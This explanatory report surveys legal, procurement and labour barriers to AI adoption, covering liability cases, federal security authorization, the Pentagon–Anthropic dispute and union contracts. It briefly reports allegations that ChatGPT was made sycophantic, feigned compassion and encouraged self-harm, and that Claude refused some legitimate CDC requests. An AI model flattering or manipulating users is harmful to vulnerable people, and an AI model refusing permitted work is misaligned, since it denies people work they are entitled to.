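A doctor may be sued for following an AI's advice to depart from customary treatment if the patient is harmed, or for ignoring an AI's warning that turns out to be right.

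In experiments with mock jurors, an AI's advice affected a doctor's legal risk. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a study in which 2,000 US adults read about a doctor who received advice from an AI and whose patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Doctors who accepted a recommendation of standard care reduced their legal risk, but those who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no similar protection.

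*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist who makes a mistake gets little legal protection from an AI that made the same one, and if the AI caught the mistake, the patient's lawyer can use that as evidence. In the brain-bleed case, support for the patient fell from 73 to 49 percent when mock jurors also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Real jurors would hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact percentages.

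Over time, doctors could also face liability for not using AI. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried them. Courts have usually deferred more to custom in medicine. But as evidence like the Swedish mammography trial accumulates, a patient could argue that a hospital was careless not to use AI.

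Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues heard this uncertainty in their interviews. A medical researcher asked whether algorithms need malpractice insurance as doctors do, and said doctors would not want instructions from an AI "unless they're going to take the liability away." Another interviewee could not say whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor would be liable. Only six of the 16 interviewees worked in or studied medicine, too few to show how common these worries are.

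The interviews also suggest that liability is only part of the explanation. Lawyers can face serious consequences if software misses an important document, but they still use AI to search case files. The medical interviewees said that doctors seldom use similar tools to search patients' histories, partly because they doubt the tools are safe or add much.

### Air Canada, Tesla and Workday

Few AI liability cases have produced a decision. One of the best known concerns Air Canada's chatbot. In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

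In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had denied liability for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission." It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

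The ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline did not explain how the chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. The decision still makes sense for a company that uses software to communicate with its customers. It did not settle what the chatbot's developer might owe.

The Tesla case tested whether a developer is responsible when a person was supposed to be supervising. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car drove through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame.

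In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The verdict suggests that a manufacturer may remain partly liable even when the human supervisor was plainly careless.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. If the court won't overturn the verdict, they want it to reduce the punitive damages to at most three times the compensatory damages. Tesla would still owe about $170 million. A jury's verdict sets no precedent for other cases, so an appeals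 decision could matter more than the award.

A third case concerns whether a software company can be liable for decisions that its customers would otherwise make themselves. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

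Federal discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because its software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" rather than just applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

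Workday can argue that it is an independent contractor, because an agent normally acts under someone else's control and employers can't inspect how Workday scores applicants. Chang (2026) replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough to make Workday an agent, even if employers rarely use it. Employers can switch off features, override a rejection or end the contract. On this view, a company that only stores applications in a database would not be an agent, but one that ranks applicants could be.

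The case has survived several challenges. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July she refused to allow an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She has not decided whether the software discriminates. If courts accept the agency theory, a developer that sells the same screening tool to thousands of employers could face claims from all of their applicants.

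### States sue OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits and shared lawyers, and that the complaints contain long identical passages.

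Eight U.S. states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that the company made the chatbot overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. In their complaints, they describe ChatGPT giving dangerous medical advice, reinforcing delusions and encouraging self-harm. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

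Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and its claims included product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*). Weeks later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the appeals court to throw out the Tesla verdict. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in late October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), bringing the number of states that have sued to at least ten.

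State consumer-protection suits are easier to win than injury suits because a state can often succeed by showing that a company deceived the public, without tracing one person's injury to a particular chatbot answer. Penalties commonly apply to each violation, so they can become very large for a product with millions of users. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

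OpenAI may also lack the protection of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally shields online services, including social media companies, from liability for what other people post. TNW (2026) reports that courts have rejected this defense for chatbots, whose words come from the company's own system.

Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would resemble a licensing requirement for building AI more than compensation for harm, and a judge may doubt that a consumer-protection statute authorises it.

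### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI that a customer uses over the internet. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

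A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. To help victims who can't see inside an AI system, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. When technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it if the victim shows that it is likely. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise from updates or further learning under their control, and can't escape liability through their terms of service.

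The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would not have applied to Moffatt's refund claim or Mobley's hiring claim.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier, including claims against companies that use AI, by letting courts presume in some cases that a breach of duty caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European developers therefore face clearer liability than before, but a suit against a hospital or employer for using AI carelessly still depends on national law.

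### What insurers will cover

A business normally buys general liability insurance against claims that it injured someone or damaged property. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. An insurer that leaves these exclusions out still covers claims involving AI on the policy's ordinary terms.

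Insurers worry about AI partly because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million in total, and will very rarely see more than 20. If all the firms use the same AI model and one fault would hit them all, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer could owe $10 billion at once.

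Stanford Law School's essay on the Nippon Life suit argues that if a developer is liable for each answer its chatbot gives, every conversation could lead to a lawsuit, which the essay calls "practically uninsurable." It proposes that courts instead ask whether the developer built in adequate safeguards, since the answer would be the same for all users.

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a startup, began offering coverage through Lloyd's of London for losses from chatbots and other AI tools that perform worse than expected. A chatbot that makes mistakes at its usual rate may therefore not trigger a payment.

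Insurance has already helped some AI services to operate. English law firms must carry professional indemnity insurance, so Garfield, the AI-based firm that recovers small debts, could not have opened without it. Doctronic told Politico in January 2026 that it had obtained a malpractice policy covering its prescribing AI.

Examples of products stopped by a lack of insurance are harder to find, perhaps because a company that can't get coverage has little reason to announce what it gave up. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports and found that liability concerns are one reason organizations abandon AI systems or never build them. They also list cost, poor data and customers who did not want the product, and they do not show how often liability was decisive.

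### Should the law shield developers?

The best argument for a liability shield is that liability can lead a firm to give up a gain, like the $30 in the example. The three attorneys general who support Tesla argue similarly that excessive punitive damages deter innovations that benefit society. A Florida bill, SB 1616, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

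In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from many civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. Developers would have to publish technical information about their models and would lose protection if they acted recklessly. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would instead let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law.

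The Stanford essay proposes a safe harbor for legal AI that meets technical conditions. The software would have to refuse to draw legal conclusions about a user's situation, keep records of its reasoning and tell users where its information about their court or jurisdiction is incomplete. Developers would get a clear standard, but the first condition would prevent many of the most useful things a legal chatbot can do. For example, it would probably have to refuse to write a tenant's letter demanding the return of a deposit.

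Opponents of liability shields can argue that a shield would let a firm save $10 by causing $200 of harm. Lawsuits also uncover information. Electrek argues that the Tesla verdict mattered because jurors saw internal evidence and compared the company's marketing with what Autopilot did. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. The judge later sanctioned the company, in October 2025, for "willful" violations.

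The RISE Act would also leave professionals as the main target for lawsuits over AI systems they can't inspect. Doctors who already want to be relieved of liability might become even less willing to use AI.

A compensation fund would treat victims better. In 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine business, Congress moved most vaccine injury claims to a no-fault program. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, now funds the program. A similar fund for AI would make costs more predictable and reduce legal fees. But if the fee that paid for the fund covered all the expected harm, the firm in the example would still pay $20 per task and keep its employee.

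To address that imbalance, law professor Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) proposes applying negligence instead of strict product liability when a supplier shows that its system is safer than a reasonable person. The firm would then pay only for careless errors, as it does with an employee. Some victims would get nothing, as people hurt by a careful human's mistake do now, though in the example there would be half as many victims.

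## Government procurement and security authorization

Before a US government agency can use a chatbot, it must buy it under federal purchasing rules, check the security of the cloud service behind it, and find an official willing to accept the remaining risk. A private firm can start using one the same day if it accepts the risk of lawsuits. The government sped up parts of the federal process in 2025. In 2026 President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude, which had already gone through that process.

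### From a vendor's offer to a civil servant's screen

A company that wants a benefits agency to use its chatbot to summarize claimants' files can often sell it through the Federal Supply Schedule, a General Services Administration (GSA) catalog of approved vendors and their prices. The agency can also award its own contract. Some agencies may sign "other transaction agreements," which fall outside the main purchasing regulation and suit technology that is still in development. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and noted that vendors sometimes offered AI tools before an agency had said it needed any.

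The chatbot runs on servers outside the agency, so it next needs approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. GSA runs this program so that a vendor can go through one security review instead of one for each agency. The vendor describes its protections, such as encryption and login controls, and an outside assessor tests them. The requirements are strictest for data whose loss would do the most damage. In mid-2024, authorization took more than a year on average, according to GSA (2025). In 2024, agencies and vendors gave the Government Accountability Office cost estimates ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars.

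Agency staff can't use a FedRAMP-approved chatbot until a senior official at the agency signs an authorization to operate. Before the official decides whether to sign, the agency must connect the chatbot to its own accounts and files, test the setup and record the remaining risks. The official can rely on FedRAMP's evidence about the vendor but is responsible for how the agency has set up the product. Agencies don't routinely publish how long this process takes or what it costs.

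Privacy and records staff must also assess how the chatbot will handle personal information. If the agency creates a new set of records that staff look up by a person's name, the Privacy Act requires a public notice, normally with 30 days for comments. Summaries that caseworkers rely on may also be federal records, which the agency must keep for a set period.

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set further requirements for "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A chatbot that recommends denying benefits would probably meet this definition, while one that summarizes a file might not. For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, train the people who oversee it and offer a way to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer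 can waive these requirements.

The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact AI uses in 2025, the most of any agency, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. But agencies classify their own projects, and an agency in a hurry has a reason to avoid the high-impact label. Agencies also apply the label inconsistently, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026).

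### Faster reviews and one-dollar chatbots

In spring 2025 FedRAMP launched 20x, a new authorization route that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks of a vendor's systems. By August, GSA said the average time for an authorization had fallen to about five weeks. FedRAMP had authorized 114 services since the fiscal year began the previous October, more than double the total for all of fiscal 2024. Later that month GSA gave priority to AI services that could meet the 20x pilot's requirements within two months (GSA 2025).

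The new route had approved only four services by then, so most of this increase must have come through the older process. The five-week figure probably measures FedRAMP's own review, not the months a vendor may spend preparing for it. ExecutiveGov reports that the new route became permanent in June 2026 and will eventually replace the old one.

There seems to be no official count of which step stops the most projects. The steps inside the agency now matter more than the FedRAMP wait, which used to be the most likely bottleneck. If the agency's steps take six months (an assumption), cutting the FedRAMP wait about tenfold, from a year to five weeks, shortens the whole process from 18 months to about seven. The agency then gets its chatbot only 2.5 times sooner. Any further speed-up would have to come mostly from the agency's own authorization and its privacy and high-impact checks.

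OMB issued a second memorandum in April 2025, on purchasing. In it, OMB told agencies to write contracts that let them switch vendors, and to stop vendors from training public models on an agency's private data without its consent. Agencies must also use an online library that GSA runs to share what they learn. GAO found that none of the four agencies it studied was ready to do this, because their policies didn't require anyone to collect lessons from past purchases. One agency may therefore spend months negotiating a contract term that another has already worked out. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

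In August 2025, price largely stopped being an obstacle, at least temporarily. Under agreements with GSA, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots for $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. Even at those prices, the products still need an authorization to operate. The companies presumably hoped that agencies would come to depend on the chatbots before the full price applied.

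### What agencies report using

The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted only about half of them (1,818).

The true growth may be smaller. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the 2024 total at 2,133, which would make the increase 69 percent. NASA reported a very large jump. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventories at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the overall rise probably reflected better reporting, new uses and NASA's increase. Brookings warns that agencies report their own figures and that some offices are unsure what to include.

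An inventory counts projects rather than how much people use them, so a chatbot that 50,000 employees open every day may take up one line, just like a pilot with ten users. Still, the figures show that slow approval did not keep AI out of government. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, before the faster FedRAMP route existed.

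### Projects that stall after the model works

Public projects can remain pilots for reasons other than security review. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe two AI projects in a large national school system that did well in early development but did not spread. All three work at an AI center in the Philippine education department.

One project estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to find those who may need a health referral. The team visited a school and had an early model within two months. Reaching more schools took over six months longer because the team had to negotiate access at many sites and work around the school calendar. About a dozen schools have used the system.

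The other project analyzes recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before it could expand, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, rules on consent, and a formal way to refer children for help. They also wanted a plan for keeping the project going when the leadership changed.

Legara and colleagues argue that testing a model's accuracy would miss these problems. They propose that officials also assess whether the institution has the approvals, the data, the staff to act on the results, the money to continue after the pilot, and a clear legal basis. An institution that lacks some of these might be able to run a small pilot but not a national program.

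Technical and institutional problems overlap more than this suggests. The photograph project needed more schools partly because its training data might not represent children elsewhere, which affects accuracy. Two projects are also too few to show how often this happens. But the argument fits the American evidence reasonably well. FedRAMP can establish that a chatbot is secure, but not whether a benefits agency has enough caseworkers to handle the cases the chatbot flags.

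### The case for slow authorization

The Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the US government, shows the risk of neglecting authorization. In November 2014 its inspector general reported that 11 of its 47 major computer systems were running without a valid authorization to operate. The next year the agency disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The hackers got in with a contractor's stolen login, not because of the missing authorizations, and the agency had not yet made everyone prove their identity in a second way. But a proper security review should find that kind of weakness and make someone responsible for fixing it.

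One FedRAMP approval can serve the whole government, so a mistake in that review can expose many agencies. This is a good reason to review a chatbot that will read tax or medical files more carefully than one that drafts press releases.

Authorization does not guarantee security. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary, through a Microsoft cloud service that FedRAMP had authorized. They used a stolen Microsoft key, and State Department staff discovered the intrusion by monitoring activity logs. A longer review before launch would probably not have prevented it. The case supports fast approval followed by close monitoring, roughly the idea behind the 20x route. But monitoring requires staff, and GovWhitePapers reports that FedRAMP lost 50 staff and half of its $22 million budget while it was introducing the new system.

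Delay has a security cost too, because employees who can't get an approved tool may use an unapproved one.

### Military security levels and GenAI.mil

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adds its own security levels to FedRAMP's. Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Top Secret systems need separate approval. A company that works on classified projects also needs a facility clearance, and vetting for Anthropic's took 18 months.

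In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial chatbots to its whole workforce for unclassified work. It began with Google's Gemini and had added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok by September 2026. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, connect other software to it or use it inside an email inbox.

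This is one person's estimate, and access may vary. In July, the platform's task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. But the complaint shows that counting approved products can overstate adoption, because an agency can approve a capable model and block the connections that make it most useful.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had passed more of these checks than most AI companies. Claude received FedRAMP's highest authorization and approval for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A month later, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

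Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Pentagon officials replied that the military needed software without such constraints and that a vendor should not be able to veto its operations.

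On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

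Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defense. GSA and the government's personnel office cut off Claude the same day. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize it, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs soon removed access as well. Most of these agencies had no part in the argument about weapons.

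Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company had to challenge them in two courts.

One of the laws, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down that designation on August 27. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had given the company no fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memorandum warning of hidden "backdoors," but the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that the day after Hegseth made the designation, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic had emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal. She blocked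 the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI vendor it liked.

The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under it on September 25 by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. The majority accepted his concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

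Lin had undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't switch off or alter a model once the military has installed it. But the model's training may still lead it to refuse a request. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a military unit might not have time for that. However, the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it and could reject one that refused too often.

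The Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026, and the dispute began over contract terms. Whether the government excluded a capable vendor for reasons other than security depends on whether such terms can themselves be a security risk. Lin's ruling supports the view that it did, but the appeals court's ruling does not.

The exclusion cost Anthropic business, but the military was able to switch to other models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work that had used Claude had already moved, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, whichever company made it. He also said that some users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and so was not a neutral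 judge.

The administration has not been united. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its blacklist of Anthropic in early September after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Other parts of the government had been talking with Anthropic since April about how to use its newer model, Mythos, to find and fix security flaws.

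On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

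## Union contracts and organized labor

Workers with enough power can use contracts to keep machines out of private workplaces. A union can bargain for limits on automation and strike if the employer refuses. It can also lobby for laws that require a human operator.

### Why dockworkers strike and drivers lobby

A strike hurts an employer only if the employer can't operate without the strikers. When dockworkers close every major port from Maine to Texas, shippers have few other ways to move their cargo. Screenwriters and actors can stop studios from making most new films and series.

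Taxi and rideshare drivers can't bargain with Waymo or strike against it, because they don't work for it. If Uber's drivers stopped work for a week, some of their passengers would take a robotaxi instead. Rideshare drivers are also usually independent contractors, who generally have no right to bargain collectively under federal labor law (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). But drivers have some influence with legislators, because they vote and other unions support them. Where the law already requires a human driver, they only have to persuade legislators not to change it.

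Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so bargaining can block AI in few private workplaces. A state law can also cover workplaces that have no union.

### The dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts. Its 2018 settlement bans "fully-automated" terminals and equipment, meaning machinery "devoid of human interaction" (ILA, 2018). Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment only after both sides agree on staffing and worker protections. If local negotiators can't agree within 90 days, the dispute goes through three further stages, the last with an outside adviser. The whole process takes at most 165 days unless both sides extend it.

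In October 2024 the union struck for three days, its first coastwide strike since 1977, and won a 62 percent raise over six years. The two sides put off negotiating over automation. A president can ask a court to suspend such a strike for 80 days, but Joe Biden had promised not to intervene. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, wrote that the savings from automation were "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" it causes workers, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Dockworker Union Ratifies Six-Year Contract at Eastern U.S. Ports*. The employers therefore faced a second strike in January with little prospect of federal help, and they settled a week before the deadline.

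The *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) from the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' group, keeps the 2018 terms in force until September 30, 2030, except where it changes them. The ban on full automation remains. Employers won broader rights to use semi-automated cranes, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, USMX reach contract agreement on automation, avoiding port strike*. In return, they must add one job for each such crane, including cranes already in use, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, these cranes move part of the way on their own, and workers lift and place the containers while watching by video. One worker can handle several cranes, so even with the added jobs the terminal needs fewer people than it would with traditional cranes.

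The added jobs look inexpensive compared with the cranes. Before the deal, LaRocco (2025), in *Reality Check*, put the pay for each added worker at $100,000 to $150,000 a year. The Port of Virginia is buying 36 automated cranes for $150 million. One extra worker per crane would cost $3.6 million to $5.4 million a year, or about 2 to 4 percent of the purchase price. The cost would be several times higher if the port had to fill each job on every shift, but this would still only make automation more expensive, not prohibit it.

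The ban on fully automated equipment seems to have held. Labor Notes reported in January 2025 that the only fully autonomous cranes in US ports were on the West Coast, where a different union had agreed to them. A port would find it hard to break the ban by hiding a crane without an operator, and the current contract, published by USMX, also has a section on audits.

The two sides disagree about whether automation makes ports more productive. The ILA told its members that a New Jersey terminal now handles nearly 10,000 truck moves a day at its gates, up from 1,500, and that automated terminals elsewhere lag behind. The employers reply in USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that ports have little spare land and need modern cranes to fit more containers into the same space. They say one terminal nearly doubled its volume this way. These figures measure different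 things, and neither compares the cost of moving a container with and without automation.

### Writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios can't credit AI as a writer, require a writer to use it, or treat its output as source material to reduce a writer's pay or credit. They must also tell writers when material they hand over came from AI. The guild kept the right to challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

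Under the contract, a studio can still generate a script with AI, but it can no longer save money by generating a poor first draft and paying a writer the lower rate for a rewrite.

The writers' 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, added little on AI. The WGA summary lists one new protection. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates new material must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers. The guild can't veto the license, and the contract sets no price.

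The 2023 actors' strike secured consent and payment for digital replicas of real performers. The 2026 contract also covers "synthetic performers," AI-generated characters that do not replicate any particular person. Producers must show that a synthetic performer adds "significant additional value," a phrase the contract does not define, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. RedShark News reports that the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, expects this test and an arbitration clause to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. Much will depend on how the first arbitrator to consider the question rules on whether saving money counts as "value."

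| Contract | Forbids | Permits on conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dockworkers (to September 2030) | Equipment that works without any human interaction | Semi-automated cranes, with agreed staffing and one added job per crane |
| Writers (to May 2030) | Crediting AI as a writer, or requiring writers to use it | Giving writers AI material, with disclosure; licensing scripts to train AI, with notice to the guild |
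| Actors (four years from 2026) | Most uses of a digital replica without the actor's consent | Synthetic performers that add "significant additional value" |

Little public evidence shows whether studios comply with the AI terms. The disclosure rule for scripts is probably the hardest to enforce, because an executive can retype a chatbot's outline and present it as their own. The contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so a new studio that hires no union members can make a film with an entirely synthetic cast.

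The writers' bargaining power may not last. In 2023 studios had no good substitute for writers, but a strike will cost them less if AI can write scripts that audiences accept. Labor Notes similarly argues that port employers want automation partly to weaken strikes. A ban on full automation therefore protects both dockworkers' current jobs and their ability to win the next contract.

### New York withdraws its robotaxi plan

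In January 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul included a robotaxi proposal in her state budget. It would have let companies apply to run pilot services without a human operator in municipalities outside New York City that opted in. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles would have set the terms, and each selected company would have paid a $1 million fee, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says 'Way-No' to Driverless Cabs* (2026).

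Hochul withdrew the proposal on February 19. Her spokesperson said that conversations with "stakeholders, including in the Legislature," had shown that it did not have enough support. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, had opposed the plan even though it excluded New York City. Its director, Bhairavi Desai, argued that drivers who lost work upstate would look for it in the city, as Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) reports.

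Some of the opposition also suited a competitor, Uber, which supports the Independent Drivers Guild. The guild welcomed the withdrawal and backs a statewide ban on robotaxis. But business groups, disability advocates and the chair of the state Senate's transportation committee, who represents Rochester, wanted the service.

Hochul withdrew her proposal before either house of the legislature had responded to her budget. Existing law already kept driverless taxis out, so the unions did not have to win a vote. One political strategist told Streetsblog he was surprised that the opposition was strong enough to make her withdraw it.

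### Blocking a law and passing one

By May 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters, which represents many truck drivers, and to the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, had blocked bills favorable to driverless-car companies in at least eight states that year. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) lists New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland among them.

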